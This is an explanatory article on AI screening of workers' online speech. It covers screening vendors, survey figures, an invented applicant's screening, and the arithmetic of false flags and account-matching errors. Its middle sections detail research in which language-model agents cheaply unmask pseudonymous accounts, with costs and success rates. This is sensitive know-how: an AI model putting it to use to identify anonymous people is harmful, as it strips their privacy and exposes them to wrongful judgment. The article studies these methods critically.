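# AI screening of workers' online speech and its chilling effects

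## Who screens workers' online speech, and how a screening runs

Social media screening of workers means searching and assessing what job applicants and employees have posted online to make employment decisions, such as whether to hire, keep or discipline them. Older research calls it cybervetting. Some employers do it themselves. Others hire specialist firms, which now use AI models to find a person's accounts, read the posts and mark some of them as risks. Governments also screen their own employees and visa holders.

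Nearly all the material is off-duty speech, meaning what a worker says outside working hours and not on the employer's behalf. A threat against a colleague counts if the worker posts it from home at night, and so does a message supporting a strike, a crude joke or a holiday photograph with a beer in it.

A pre-employment check happens once, during hiring, while continuous monitoring continues after the person starts work. Ferretly, a Maryland screening firm, sells a version that scans an employee's new public posts on a schedule and emails the employer when one contains nudity, drug references, extremist symbols or a keyword the employer chose. Many employers also watch the messages staff send through company email, chat and laptops, but that is a separate practice with its own products and rules, and it mostly concerns speech at work.

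### From hand searches to language models

CareerBuilder, an American job site, first asked employers in 2006 whether they used social networking sites to research candidates, and 11% did. The share rose to 22% in 2008 and 60% in 2016, according to CareerBuilder's *60% of employers are peeking into candidates’ social media profiles*. SHRM, the professional association for human resources staff, found a lower share among them in 2015, when 43% screened candidates online. CareerBuilder also surveyed hiring managers, who have less training in employment law, which may explain part of the gap. Both groups screened manually and mostly informally, by searching for a candidate's name and scrolling through the results.

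Firms that searched applicants' online speech for a fee appeared around 2010. In July 2011 the New York Times reported on Social Intelligence, then a year old, which gathered what applicants had said or done online over the previous seven years. Currier, in *Social Media History Becomes a New Job Hurdle*, quotes the newspaper's description of the resulting dossier, which contained professional honors and charitable work, plus anything on a fixed list of negatives: racist remarks, references to drugs, sexually explicit material, flagrant displays of weapons or bombs, and violent activity. Today's products flag much the same things, meaning they mark posts that fall into a category the employer wants to see.

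The way screening software analyzes posts has changed a great deal. The simplest tools compare posts with a list of words, so they cannot distinguish a photographer's "shoot" from a gunman's. Vendors still sell such lists. CNet Technologies' *Social Media Screening*, for example, offers up to 500 custom keywords in addition to its standard categories. In 2019 Ferretly (2019) launched a product that used sentiment analysis to score the emotional tone of text and machine learning to sort text and images into 12 risk classifications, typically within half an hour. Five years later Ferretly (2024) added AI-written summaries of flagged posts and image categories for rude gestures and weapons.

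A language model processes the whole post, sometimes together with its picture or the comment it answers, and classifies it, for example as a threat. The picture matters in memes because it can change the meaning of a harmless caption. Ferretly now advertises "behavioral context across text and images, not a keyword list", without naming the models it uses. It also analyzes video, audio, likes, replies, shares and reposts. Likes had already caused an argument in 2020, when a worker published a report from the rival firm Fama that listed posts the worker had only liked.

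### The market in 2026

Callum Borchers wrote about the current trade in the Wall Street Journal in July 2026. According to Cyprus Mail's account of his article, Ferretly's clients include Deloitte, Ally Financial and the advertising agency BBDO. Detailed screening was once largely for executives and other senior people whose behavior could embarrass a company. Cheaper technology has since extended it to customer-facing jobs and, in some businesses, to much more junior ones. Ferretly's chief executive, Darrin Lipscomb, told the Journal that some clients now screen every customer-facing hire, according to the staffing firm 4 Corner Resources. The firm's president, Pete Newsome, says that two years ago the subject almost never came up with hiring managers outside executive searches, and that it is now routine even for warehouse and call-center roles. That is one recruiter's impression, but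 the prices make it believable. Ferretly's start at $29 a screen, and Fama's *Choose Your Report* offers a single report for $34.99.

Figures for the size of the market come from the vendors and need some care. Fama, a Los Angeles company founded in 2015, says that it has delivered more than 45 million reports and has over 3,600 customers. But Fama (2023) gave the same number of reports in April 2023, when the company had nearly 1,200 customers and was buying Social Intelligence. The number of customers has since tripled, so Fama has most likely not updated the number of reports. The 2023 figures work out to about 37,500 reports per customer, which is a lot for an ordinary employer but more plausible if the customers include background-check companies that resell Fama's work.

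Ferretly claims in *AI-Powered Social Media Screening* to have more than 1,000 customers. It also sells to private investigators and to brands that vet influencers, so an unknown share of that total has nothing to do with employment. The company's descriptions of its product vary. *Social Media Background Checks*, its guide for employers, lists 13 risk classifications in about 50 languages, while its product page lists 14 categories and, in different places, "over 200" and "230+" languages.

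The best available figures on growth come from First Advantage, a large background-check company. *Background Checks Have Become More Indispensable — and Customizable — in 2025* (Stringer, 2025) reports that social media checks rose 47% between 2022 and 2024 in financial and business services, and 456% in healthcare from a low starting point, but gives no absolute counts. In the company's 2024 customer survey, 33% of respondents had withheld an offer or dismissed someone because of information from social media, up from 14% a year earlier.

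It is harder to tell how many employers pay for continuous monitoring. The Journal reported only that some do. Vendors are promoting it. Fama has launched Pulse Employee Screening, a product for current staff, and Fama (2026) tells employers that "one-time screenings are not enough", though the company would gain repeat business if they followed that advice.

### Where "70% of employers" comes from

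Articles about AI screening often open with the statement that about 70% of employers check candidates' social media. *Employers Turn to AI to Screen Candidates' Social Media* (2026), by the American employment law firm Fisher Phillips, gives this figure in its first line with no source or date.

The 70% figure comes from a survey of 2,380 hiring and human resource managers at private-sector employers in the United States, which the Harris Poll ran for CareerBuilder between February 16 and March 9, 2017. CareerBuilder published the results in *Number of Employers Using Social Media to Screen Candidates at All-Time High* (2017). A repeat in spring 2018, with a sample of more than 1,000, also found 70%. Even Ferretly, a vendor, objects in *The most-quoted statistic about online conduct and hiring is nine years old* that writers still quote the early 2017 figure as current. Ferretly also says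 that no major employer study on the subject has been conducted since 2020, but this overlooks a Harris Poll from December 2022.

In CareerBuilder's 2017 survey, 70% of respondents reported using social media to screen candidates before hiring. A company could answer yes whether one manager glanced at a finalist's Facebook page or software checked every applicant, and CareerBuilder reported nothing about AI.

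*Social Media Integral to Recruiting as Most Businesses Use It to Source* (Express Employment Professionals, 2023) reports the results of the December 2022 poll of 1,002 American hiring decision-makers. It found that 70% of companies used social media to research candidates, the same share as before, but only 17% researched every candidate. Of the companies that did such research, 80% did it directly rather than through an outside service. If the remaining 20% all used outside services, they made up about 14% of all companies, and those services did not necessarily use AI.

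Formal, purchased searches were rarer still in 2018. That year, 8% of employers surveyed by the background screeners' trade association said their checks included a social media search, according to Security Magazine's *Background Screening Utilized by 95% of U.S. Employers* (2018). CareerBuilder's survey found 70% for the second time in the same year. The samples differ, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the 70% ran the searches themselves instead of buying them.

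These surveys support the claim that most American employers look at posts at least some of the time. None of the surveys measured AI screening, and the share of employers that use it is unknown.

Employers also check workers' social media after hiring them. Security Magazine's *70 Percent Of Employers Check Candidates’ Social Media Profiles* reports that in 2018, 48% of employers used social networking sites to research current employees, 10% of them daily, and 34% had found something that led them to reprimand or fire someone.

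### Why employers do it

In the 2018 survey, 58% of the managers who looked at candidates' profiles were looking for information that supported the candidate's qualifications, and 22% were looking for a reason not to hire. A purchased screening report has a narrower purpose, since it mainly lists risks.

The strongest reason for screening is safety. Someone who publicly threatens or harasses people may do the same to colleagues or customers, and a criminal record check will not show it unless the conduct reached the courts. An employer that ignored such posts might also face a negligent hiring claim, a lawsuit arguing that it should have known the person was dangerous. In Fama's figures for 2025, however, threats were at most about a fifth of flagged behavior. Online harassment and trolling made up 37.2%, intolerance 23.9% and sexually explicit misconduct 17.8%.

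Employers also worry about their reputation and how other people will react to a worker's posts. Fama's *Social Media Screening for Employment Because Behavior Matters* cites employees who "celebrate violence" online and the immediate consequences for their companies. Recruiting Headlines' *Social Media Background Checks Becoming More Prevalent* describes a Harris Poll in which 88% of American hiring managers said they would consider firing someone over personal posts. The leading grounds were damage to the company's reputation (59%) and disclosure of confidential information (58%), and 50% named showing or mentioning illegal drug use. Elizabeth Mobley, Express's office manager in Georgia, recalled a client that ended a worker's assignment over a picture with alcohol and a racist caption. Such cases may be getting more common. HR Acuity, which sells software for handling workplace complaints,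 found that the share of organizations seeing a rise in cases related to social media has gone from 22% to 39% since 2024.

A newer reason for screening is fraud. The Markup (2026), an American news outlet, found suspicious applications for its own job openings. Some gave LinkedIn addresses that were broken, or that led to near-empty profiles or to profiles listing different employers from the résumé. In at least one case, two totally different résumés arrived under the same name, mailing address and phone number. An employer checking for fraud wants to see that an online history exists, whatever it contains. The verification company RefAssured is building software to flag candidates whose online presence looks suspiciously thin, and its marketing chief, Vinda Souza, told the Journal that a presence which suddenly disappears "would invite inquiry". A real applicant who deletes old accounts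 for privacy can look much the same. Employers differ on how much an empty record should count. In 2017, 57% told CareerBuilder they were less likely to interview a candidate they could not find online, whereas in the December 2022 poll 86% of hiring managers said they were likely to consider a candidate with no online presence.

### One screening from order to decision

Denise Hartley, an invented applicant, applies for a customer-service job at an American bank. The bank uses a screening firm, and her screening roughly follows the order that Ferretly sets out for employers.

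1. Order and consent. The bank sends the firm Denise's name and résumé. Denise gets a notice that the check will take place and signs an authorization. US law calls for both because an outside firm is preparing a consumer report, meaning a report on a person that is used for decisions such as hiring. CFPB's *Fama Technologies*, an entry in the US consumer finance regulator's list of reporting companies, explains that people can request any file Fama holds on them and dispute errors in it.

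2. Account matching. The firm decides which online accounts belong to Denise. Ferretly scores profiles against the name, photo and other identifiers, and reportedly alerts an employer once it is 70% confident. EBC Global, a British provider, starts from a full name and three personal details, such as a mobile number, an email address and a current employer. Denise has Facebook and Instagram accounts in her own name and a Reddit account under a nickname. Another Denise Hartley lives in the same city.

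3. Collection. The software gathers the public material from the matched accounts. Ferretly covers eight large platforms, from Facebook and LinkedIn to TikTok and Reddit, as well as news sites and the wider web. For Denise this comes to 2,000 posts, comments and likes over eleven years.

4. Flagging. A model sorts the material into the employer's categories and flags four of Denise's posts. In one she jokes that she will murder the office printer (threats). In another she repeats an insult that a stranger shouted at her, in order to complain about it (prejudice). The third is a photograph from a beer garden (alcohol), and in the fourth she grumbles about pay at her last job (disparagement). The bank could have asked for more. Ferretly's sample report also has a count for "Politics/Government".

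5. Report. The firm removes signs of race, religion, age, disability and other protected characteristics, then sends the bank the findings by category with the posts attached. A human analyst may check the flags first. Ferretly sells this as an option and typically returns the report within 24 hours, while CNet Technologies has analysts review every report.

6. Decision. The bank decides what the flags mean, since Ferretly's reports carry no recommendation to hire or reject. Turning Denise down because of the report would be an adverse action, the legal term for a decision against a person based on such a report. Before taking it the bank must send her a copy and a summary of her rights, as Fisher Phillips explains, and she can then say that the printer is unharmed.

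Under continuous monitoring, the firm keeps collecting, flagging and reporting for as long as the employer pays. A manager who personally looks Denise up online skips most of the safeguards. Nobody asks for her consent or hides her religion from the person deciding, and she may never learn why the bank stopped considering her. The 2022 poll suggests that these informal searches were still much more common than screening by a firm.

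### How to count the errors

Suppose a firm screens 10,000 applicants, and 200 of them really have posted something that belongs in the employer's categories. The share of true cases among everyone screened is the base rate, here 2%. The system flags 645 people:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has posted such content | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Has not | 465 | 9,335 | 9,800 |
| Total | 645 | 9,355 | 10,000 |

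Recall is the share of true cases that the system finds, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless people it wrongly flags, here 465 of 9,800, or 4.7%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 180 of 645, or 28%, so nearly three quarters of the people on the employer's list are wrongly flagged. Precision is low despite the high recall and low false positive rate because harmless applicants outnumber the others 49 to 1, and even a small error rate among so many people produces a lot of wrong flags.

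The total of 645 flags matches Fama's figure for 2025, when 6.45% of its screenings turned up misconduct risks, but the division into right and wrong flags is invented. A far better system could produce the same total. If 600 of the 10,000 had posted such content and the software caught 540 of them, there would be 105 wrong flags and precision would be 84%. So an employer can't tell from a vendor's flag rate how far to trust a flag. Fama's announcement that its rate had risen 34% in a year is hard to interpret for the same reason. Worse behavior would raise the rate, but so would looser flagging or a wider search, and Fama has been adding sources such as YouTube and Bluesky.

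A false positive rate can also be low per post but high per person. If the software wrongly flags one harmless post in a thousand, Denise, who has 2,000 items, can expect two false flags. Her chance of getting at least one is about 86% if the errors are independent. A vendor could accurately advertise a false positive rate of 0.1% per post even if the software flagged most harmless people with long histories. Errors may also fall more heavily on some groups than on others. In employment law, a selection procedure has an adverse impact when it passes one protected group at a markedly lower rate than another.

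Some flags are correct but of little use. Denise's beer-garden photograph does show alcohol, but it may not predict how she would treat the bank's customers. An assessment's validity is how well it predicts what it is meant to predict, and counting correct flags cannot measure that.

Account matching has its own precision, which is the share of matched accounts that really belong to the person. If the firm adds another Denise Hartley's account to this one's file, the bank will judge her by someone else's posts, even if the software reads every post correctly.

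## Finding a person's accounts

A screening firm has to decide which accounts belong to the applicant before it can assess any posts. Sometimes this is easy because the résumé links to a LinkedIn page or the applicant has supplied an Instagram handle. Otherwise, the firm compares what it knows about the person with what each profile shows, and it may miss an account or include one that belongs to a stranger.

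### What links an account to a person

A person's name is the obvious place to start, but many people share the same name. In *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks*, Goga, Loiseau and colleagues (2015) studied several thousand people whose profiles on different networks they had already linked through email addresses. They found that 97% of these people gave consistent real names on Facebook and LinkedIn, but 60% of the Twitter profiles had exactly the same name as a stranger on Facebook. Usernames are more distinctive, and only 25% of the Twitter profiles had the same username as a stranger on Facebook. But people use them less consistently, and only 38% had similar usernames on both sites.

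Photographs were little help in finding a person's accounts in 2015, because the software could only match copies of the same picture and just 8% of people used one picture on both Twitter and Facebook. Facial recognition can match different pictures of the same face. 4 Corner Resources describes facial recognition linking an anonymous OnlyFans account's profile photo to an image elsewhere online.

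An employer, school or city alone can match thousands of people, but all three together may match only one. Posts contain many such biographical details, and language models have made it practical to use them to identify who wrote the posts.

Some accounts imitate a real person. Goga and colleagues looked at 1.4 million Twitter profiles and found 18,662, a little over 1%, that had at least one lookalike on the same site. Some of the lookalikes may not have been impersonators. Matching software has trouble rejecting a deliberate fake because the fake copies the name, photo and biography that the software compares. Facial recognition doesn't help, since the copied photo shows the applicant.

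Shared accounts cause a different problem, because a screener can correctly match an account to an applicant and still attribute someone else's posts to them. A couple may run one Facebook page, or the members of a band may post from one Instagram account. A matching score only estimates whether the account belongs to the applicant, not who wrote a particular post. Often the simplest way to find out is to ask the applicant.

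Small tests can make matching look much easier than it is. Goga and colleagues first tested ordinary classifiers on a random sample of 850 people with profiles on both Twitter and Facebook, and the classifiers found over 90% of the true matches at 95% precision. In a more realistic test, which compared each Twitter profile with an average of 320 Facebook profiles that had similar names, they found only 19% at the same precision. A method designed for people with at most one matching profile raised this to 29%, and paid human workers found 40% under similar conditions.

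### What 70% confidence means

Matching software usually estimates from the evidence how likely an account is to belong to the applicant, and counts it as a match if that probability is above a cutoff. With a higher cutoff, the software wrongly matches fewer strangers' accounts but misses more of the applicant's real ones.

Ferretly's cutoff for alerting an employer is a match score of 70%, according to Cyprus Mail. 4 Corner Resources warns that at this cutoff "roughly 3 in 10 flags could point at the wrong person". That would be the expected share only if the scores were accurate and every match scored exactly 70%.

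Scores are well calibrated if 70% of the matches scored 70% are right, 90% of those scored 90% are right, and so on. Each alert then has at least a 70% chance of being right, and the average chance is higher. If 60 of 100 alerts score 95%, 20 score 85% and 20 score 70%, about 12 will point to the wrong person, and about six of those will be among the 20 that scored 70%. An employer who sees the individual scores can check those 20 first.

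If the scores are badly calibrated, matches scored at 70% could be right much more or less often than 70% of the time. Calibration can vary widely between language models. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people, then asked 15 configurations of language models to name each person and rate their own confidence. For six configurations, between 89% and 97% of the answers rated "high" or "very high" were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro's "very high" answers were correct 97% of the time, but its "high" answers only 44%. A screening firm that chose its threshold for one model and then switched to another could therefore start sending employers far more wrong matches without noticing. When Wen and Li took web search away from DeepSeek-V4 Flash, the share of its "very high" answers that were correct fell from 99% to 55%.

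Scores can also be right on average but wrong for certain people. Software that ignores how common a name is will score matches too high for people with common names and too low for people with rare ones.

The chance of an error also grows with the number of accounts in a report. If a firm attributes five accounts to Denise and each has a 90% chance of being hers, the chance that all five are hers is only 59%, assuming the errors are independent.

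Ferretly keeps strong matches automatically and asks the customer to confirm the rest, unless the customer uses Ferretly's analysts. Its product page doesn't give the score at which a match counts as strong, or any error rate for matching. To confirm a match, a manager has to look at the profile and may see the applicant's race or religion, which the finished report is supposed to hide.

### Accounts under another name

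Many people use a nickname online so that their employer won't connect the account with them. This gave reasonable protection when identifying someone took an investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, February 2026) tested how well language models could do the same work.

The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so their identities were known. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a description of each user. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and declined to guess 86 times. (These counts add up to 337, one short of the total.) About 90% of its guesses were right. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, while Ferretly's prices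 start at $29 per screen, so a firm could afford to run such a search on every applicant.

Results were weaker on Reddit. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics and got 5 wrong. Among 36 people who had posted in a software careers forum, it identified 9 and got 1 wrong. The researchers think the careers group was harder to identify because many of its members discussed general software topics without mentioning their employers or projects.

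A screening firm works in the opposite direction, starting with a known person and looking for their account. Lermen and colleagues also tested this, by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, their best method found 45.1% of the matches, while an older method that compared lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. The paper's separate analysis of pool size gives 33.0% for the same number of accounts and the same precision, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both figures are hundreds of times higher than the older method's.

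Matching gets harder as the number of possible accounts grows. At 90% precision, recall was 68% with 1,000 accounts to choose from and 55% with 89,000. The researchers extrapolate that it would be about 45% with a million.

People who post more are easier to find. In a test that linked users across Reddit film communities, researchers matched 3.1% of people who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more, at 90% precision (meaning that 90% of the proposed matches were correct). Starting again under a new nickname may not help much. The researchers also split thousands of Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and could match 67% of them at the same precision.

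The Hacker News and LinkedIn results probably overstate how many hidden accounts a screening firm would find. People who publicly link their accounts may care less about anonymity and reveal more about themselves than people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and say the edited Hacker News profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better to ordinary users. But everyone in these tests had a true match to find, whereas many job applicants have no hidden account.

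Models have also improved quickly. One comparison used 143 of Wen and Li's interviews, in each of which at least one model had already identified the person. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of these people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95%. On the full set of 822 interviews, the five best configurations identified 47% to 48%. The interviewees had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so Wen and Li warn against treating the results as an estimate for the general population.

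Leaving out names gives limited protection. After Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organizations in the 143 interviews, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Three models identified between 15% and 28% of the full set without searching the web, using what they had learned in training. An employer would find such a match hard to check, because the model may have no web page to cite. Models also sometimes failed when the right person had appeared in the search results, and in 81.6% of those failures they named a specific wrong person.

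Neither study tested a commercial screening product, so it is unclear how close the firms come to these results. Ferretly advertises "agentic AI search" and promises in *Tech & Gig Platforms* to find people's accounts "even when they try to hide it". Paleka told CyberScoop that AI tools have made it substantially easier to identify pseudonymous people. An Australian public servant lost a job over anonymous tweets years before these tools existed, but employers can now afford to look for such accounts routinely.

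### When most people have no hidden account

When some applicants have no hidden account, a search has more chances to match someone to a stranger's account. Lermen and colleagues examined this by adding 5,000 users whose histories had no matching second part to the split Reddit histories. They calculated that a slightly simpler version of their method, with 90% of its proposed matches correct, could find about 48% of the true matches if everyone had one, but only about 9% if one person in 10,000 did. The share fell because keeping the same precision meant rejecting many more uncertain matches, including true ones.

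The 9% figure is less certain than it looks. With so few true matches, one wrong guess among the 5,000 added users would have pushed the calculated precision far below 90%, so the method must have made none at that level of caution. But even with zero errors in 5,000 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.06%. At that rate, nearly all of the guesses would be wrong if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This matters less for screening, because probably far more than one person in 10,000 has a hidden account.

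A firm that keeps the same cutoff for everyone makes the opposite trade. It still finds the same share of hidden accounts, but its precision falls. Suppose it screens 1,000 people, of whom 200 have a hidden account, and performs as well as the agent did on Hacker News. It correctly finds 67% of the 200 accounts, which is 134. It also makes a wrong guess for 7.4% of everyone, matching the agent's 25 errors in 338, which is 74 people. Of its 208 matches, 134 are right, so precision is about 64% instead of 90%. With other numbers of hidden accounts, the results would be:

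| People with a hidden account, out of 1,000 | Right matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 670 | 74 | 90% |
| 500 | 335 | 74 | 82% |
| 200 | 134 | 74 | 64% |
| 100 | 67 | 74 | 48% |

The figure of 200 is invented, since nobody knows how many applicants have hidden accounts. The example also assumes that the firm makes at most one guess per person, that finding an account from a name is as hard as finding a name from an account, and that applicants are as easy to identify as the Hacker News users. If applicants are harder to identify, the firm will make fewer correct matches and precision will be even lower.

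The most doubtful assumption is that the firm guesses wrongly equally often for people with and without a hidden account. The agent failed to identify 112 of the Hacker News users, and named the wrong person for 25 of them (22%). People without a hidden account may be more like those 112, because the search finds no right answer for them either. If the firm guesses wrongly for 22% of the 800 people without a hidden account, it attaches a stranger's account to almost 180 of them, and precision falls to about 41%. The firm could avoid many of these errors by guessing less often, but it would then find fewer real accounts.

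In the original example, about 59 of the 74 people with a wrong match have no hidden account at all. They have little reason to suspect a mistake unless they see the report. Goga and colleagues mention a lawsuit that accused Spokeo, a company that sells information about people, of harming someone's job prospects with inaccurate data. As with Fama, people can ask Ferretly for any file it holds on them, according to CFPB's *Ferretly*.

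### Guesses based on a username

A model can also guess the traits of the person behind an account. This could help a firm decide whether the account fits a résumé, but it may also reveal traits that an employer shouldn't consider. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models with web access only an X username and asked them for the user's age group, gender, social class and politics.

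The researchers first created 48 artificial accounts, but X suspended 21, leaving 27 for the main analysis. They then tested GPT-4o and o3 on 1,384 real accounts, whose owners had given their details in a 2018 survey. Both models were right more than half the time on every trait, except o3 on politics. They describe this as substantially better than chance, since most questions had three or four possible answers.

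That comparison is too generous to the models. They should be compared with always choosing the most common answer, and scores above 50% don't show that they beat it. For age, one answer covered everyone from 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey was 33, so always choosing that answer would probably have been right most of the time. The researchers also combined three of the five political categories into "moderate" and three of the five class categories into "middle".

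All three models tested on the artificial accounts also made guesses about suspended accounts, where only the name and picture were visible. Their guesses about gender and politics were about as accurate as for working accounts, which suggests that the models relied mainly on names and pictures, though the evidence is weak because there were so few accounts. If screening software behaves the same way, it could reject an applicant's real account because the username sounds like someone of another age or gender, or accept a stranger's account because the username seems to fit the applicant.

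### When a search finds nothing

RefAssured's planned software would treat a thin online history as a warning sign of fraud, but a search can also find nothing because the matching failed. Lermen and colleagues' agent gave no answer for 86 of 338 Hacker News users, about a quarter, although all had a public LinkedIn profile. In Goga and colleagues' data, 7% of people who used both Twitter and Facebook had no consistent name, username, location, photo or friends across the two sites. A firm that relied on those details would miss one of the two profiles.

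Accounts also disappear for ordinary reasons, and it is fairly common for one several years old to have vanished. Of the 1,901 Twitter accounts in the 2018 survey that Alizadeh and colleagues reused, only 1,384 were still active and accessible under the same username when they ran their test. Some owners of the other 27% may have changed their usernames. Platforms also remove accounts, as X did with 21 of the researchers' own.

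When few applicants are fake, most of those flagged for a thin online history can be real. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 applicants are fake, and that an employer flags all 10 but also 5% of the real applicants. About 60 people are then flagged, and 50 of them are real. A video call or a check with a former employer could clear most of the real applicants, whereas rejecting everyone flagged would turn away five real applicants for each fake one.

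## Deciding which posts to flag

Once a firm has matched an applicant's accounts, it has to decide which posts, comments and likes to show the employer. The employer chooses the categories to flag, someone turns each category into a rule, a model applies the rules to every item, and sometimes a person checks the result. A mistake at any of these steps can put a harmless post in the report or leave out a real threat.

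### From a category to a flag

Vendors start from a standard set of categories. Asurint, a background-check company that includes Fama's findings in its own reports, lists Fama's categories as harassment, intolerance, sex, violence, threats, crime, cannabis and other drugs. Ferretly also covers politics and disparagement. In its guide *What is Social Media Background Screening?*, Phyllo, another vendor, gives political commentary and mentions of competitors as examples of categories that customers can add. Fama, by contrast, advises employers in its template *What to Include in Social Media Screening Policies* to tie flagged content to business risk and workplace safety, and not to judge anyone's lifestyle, political beliefs or hobbies. For many jobs, though, Fama's own cannabis category is hard to distinguish from lifestyle.

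A category name such as "threats" is too vague to apply by itself. Denise's joke about murdering the office printer counts as a threat if the rule covers any violent language, but not if it covers only statements of intent to hurt a person. The rule must also specify whether song lyrics, quotations and liked posts count.

A screening firm that uses a language model can put the employer's rule directly into the prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each post. In October, Fama (2026) announced Lens, a product that relies on the customer's own policy. But companies usually write such policies for managers to interpret, and a phrase like "conduct that reflects badly on the company" leaves nearly the whole decision to the model.

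The result also depends on what the model receives along with the post. If the model gets only the sentence in which Denise repeated a stranger's insult, it can't tell who said it, but if it also gets her previous post, which describes the incident, it can recognize the quotation. Processing more context takes more computation, and some context is unavailable because the other person in a conversation has deleted their comments or made their account private. When an applicant has only liked a post, the model has none of the applicant's own words to interpret.

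Many systems give each post a score for each category, and the firm sets the cutoff above which a post is flagged. A language model can also write a reason for its label, which saves the reviewer time. But it can write an equally fluent reason for a wrong label, so the reviewer still has to read the post.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes how websites combine such scores with human judgment. A person can review every case or only the posts close to the cutoff, or the software can act alone. Reviewing only the close cases saves work but misses harmless posts that score far above the cutoff, as a joke containing the word "murder" may well do. Ferretly makes review by its own analysts optional, and its April 2026 comparison of vendors lists analyst review as mandatory at Fama. Reviewers who see only the flagged posts can remove wrong flags, but they can't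 add threats that the software missed.

### Keyword lists, classifiers and language models

A keyword list is cheap, and an applicant can easily see which word caused the flag. But it catches harmless complaints like "I'll murder this printer" and misses threats like "I know which bus you take home". Phyllo's software also looks for variants and synonyms of the customer's keywords. This should find more posts that deserve a flag, but it will also flag more that don't.

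A trained classifier is a model that has learned from thousands of posts that people have labeled, for example as hateful or harmless. It weighs the words together, so it can learn that "kill" is usually harmless before "time" or "the lights". It can also learn misleading patterns from its examples. Hartmann and colleagues mention a collection of tweets in which a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on it could score well partly by recognizing that person's style. The commercial services they tested often predicted hate speech from the mere mention of a group, such as the word "black".

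Classifiers are cheap to run. At the price Hartmann and colleagues list for Amazon's service, processing Denise's 2,000 items would cost about 20 cents if each had 100 characters. Adding a category is expensive, though, because someone has to collect and label new examples.

A prompted language model needs no new examples, since the employer can describe a category in ordinary words. The model can process a post together with its thread, picture and date, and it can apply a rule with exceptions, such as "ignore quotations that the writer condemns". It costs more per post, and its results are less stable, because a small change to the rule's wording or an update to the model can change which posts it flags. The firm won't notice these changes unless it regularly reruns the same test posts.

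Firms can combine these methods, for instance by using a classifier to pick out a few hundred posts and a language model to assess them. The language model can correct the classifier's wrong flags, but it never receives the posts the classifier didn't flag.

### The 340-page report

The best-known failure is the Fama report that a worker published in 2020 after applying for a job at a religious organization. BetaNews' *The surprising state of social media background checks in 2020* (2020) describes more than 340 pages of flags, including every tweet the applicant had liked that contained a four-letter word or mentioned alcohol. The software marked "trans", "cis" and "homosexuals" as bad language. It also labeled some tweets as positive signs of character, although many were clearly ironic. The article's writer works for a background-check company and so has a commercial interest in the subject.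 However, Seitz, a Daily Dot reporter, described similar pages in a TikTok video about an alleged Fama report, with liked tweets marked "Bad" for swearing.

These mistakes are typical of a keyword list, yet Fama said at the time that it used machine learning and natural language processing. Fama has since received approval for a US patent on its machine learning method, with a priority date of November 2015. An employer therefore learns little from a vendor's statement that its product uses AI.

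Since 2020, Fama has dropped swearing and alcohol from its standard categories, at least in Asurint's list, and current language models can tell an insult from a word that merely names a group. But a better model doesn't help if the employer screens for the wrong things. An employer that adds "profanity" as a category and includes likes will still get a list of posts the worker liked, each correctly flagged for swearing.

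Background checks may still flag likes as political activity or profanity. Redact, which sells software for deleting old posts, retells a Reddit user's account of a check by Sterling, a large background-check company. The check reportedly flagged the user's like of a photo from a "No Kings" protest as political activity and their like of a comment as profanity. The account is unverified, and the user passed the check overall.

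### How often moderation software is wrong

No one seems to have published an independent test of an employment screening product. The closest evidence comes from content moderation, where websites use similar software to find posts that break their rules.

Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024, using more than five million queries. They gave each service posts that people had already labeled as hateful or harmless and compared the results. The table covers three collections of posts. Each cell gives the false positive rate, followed by the share of hateful posts the service missed.

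| Service | Long comments with open hate speech | Short posts with open hate speech | Posts with indirect hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% |

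Short posts caused the most wrong flags. Every service flagged at least 41% of harmless short posts, a problem for screening because most social media posts are short. Indirect hate speech, which relies on stereotypes or insinuation instead of slurs, was easier to miss, and every service missed more than 20% of it. For example, a post that ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin is plainly racist but uses no offensive words.

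Part of the problem is the choice of cutoff. In a fourth collection, which was partly machine-written, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Yet it would score a randomly chosen hateful statement higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower cutoff would therefore have caught many more hateful statements, but also wrongly flagged more harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give customers better guidance on choosing a cutoff.

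These error rates would be far too high for a screening. Amazon's service made the fewest errors overall on long comments, but its 7.5% false positive rate would still produce 150 wrong flags for someone with 2,000 harmless posts. A larger share of the flags would also be wrong. About half of the comments in the test were hateful, so roughly 92% of Amazon's flags were correct. If only one comment in a hundred were hateful, only 11% of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

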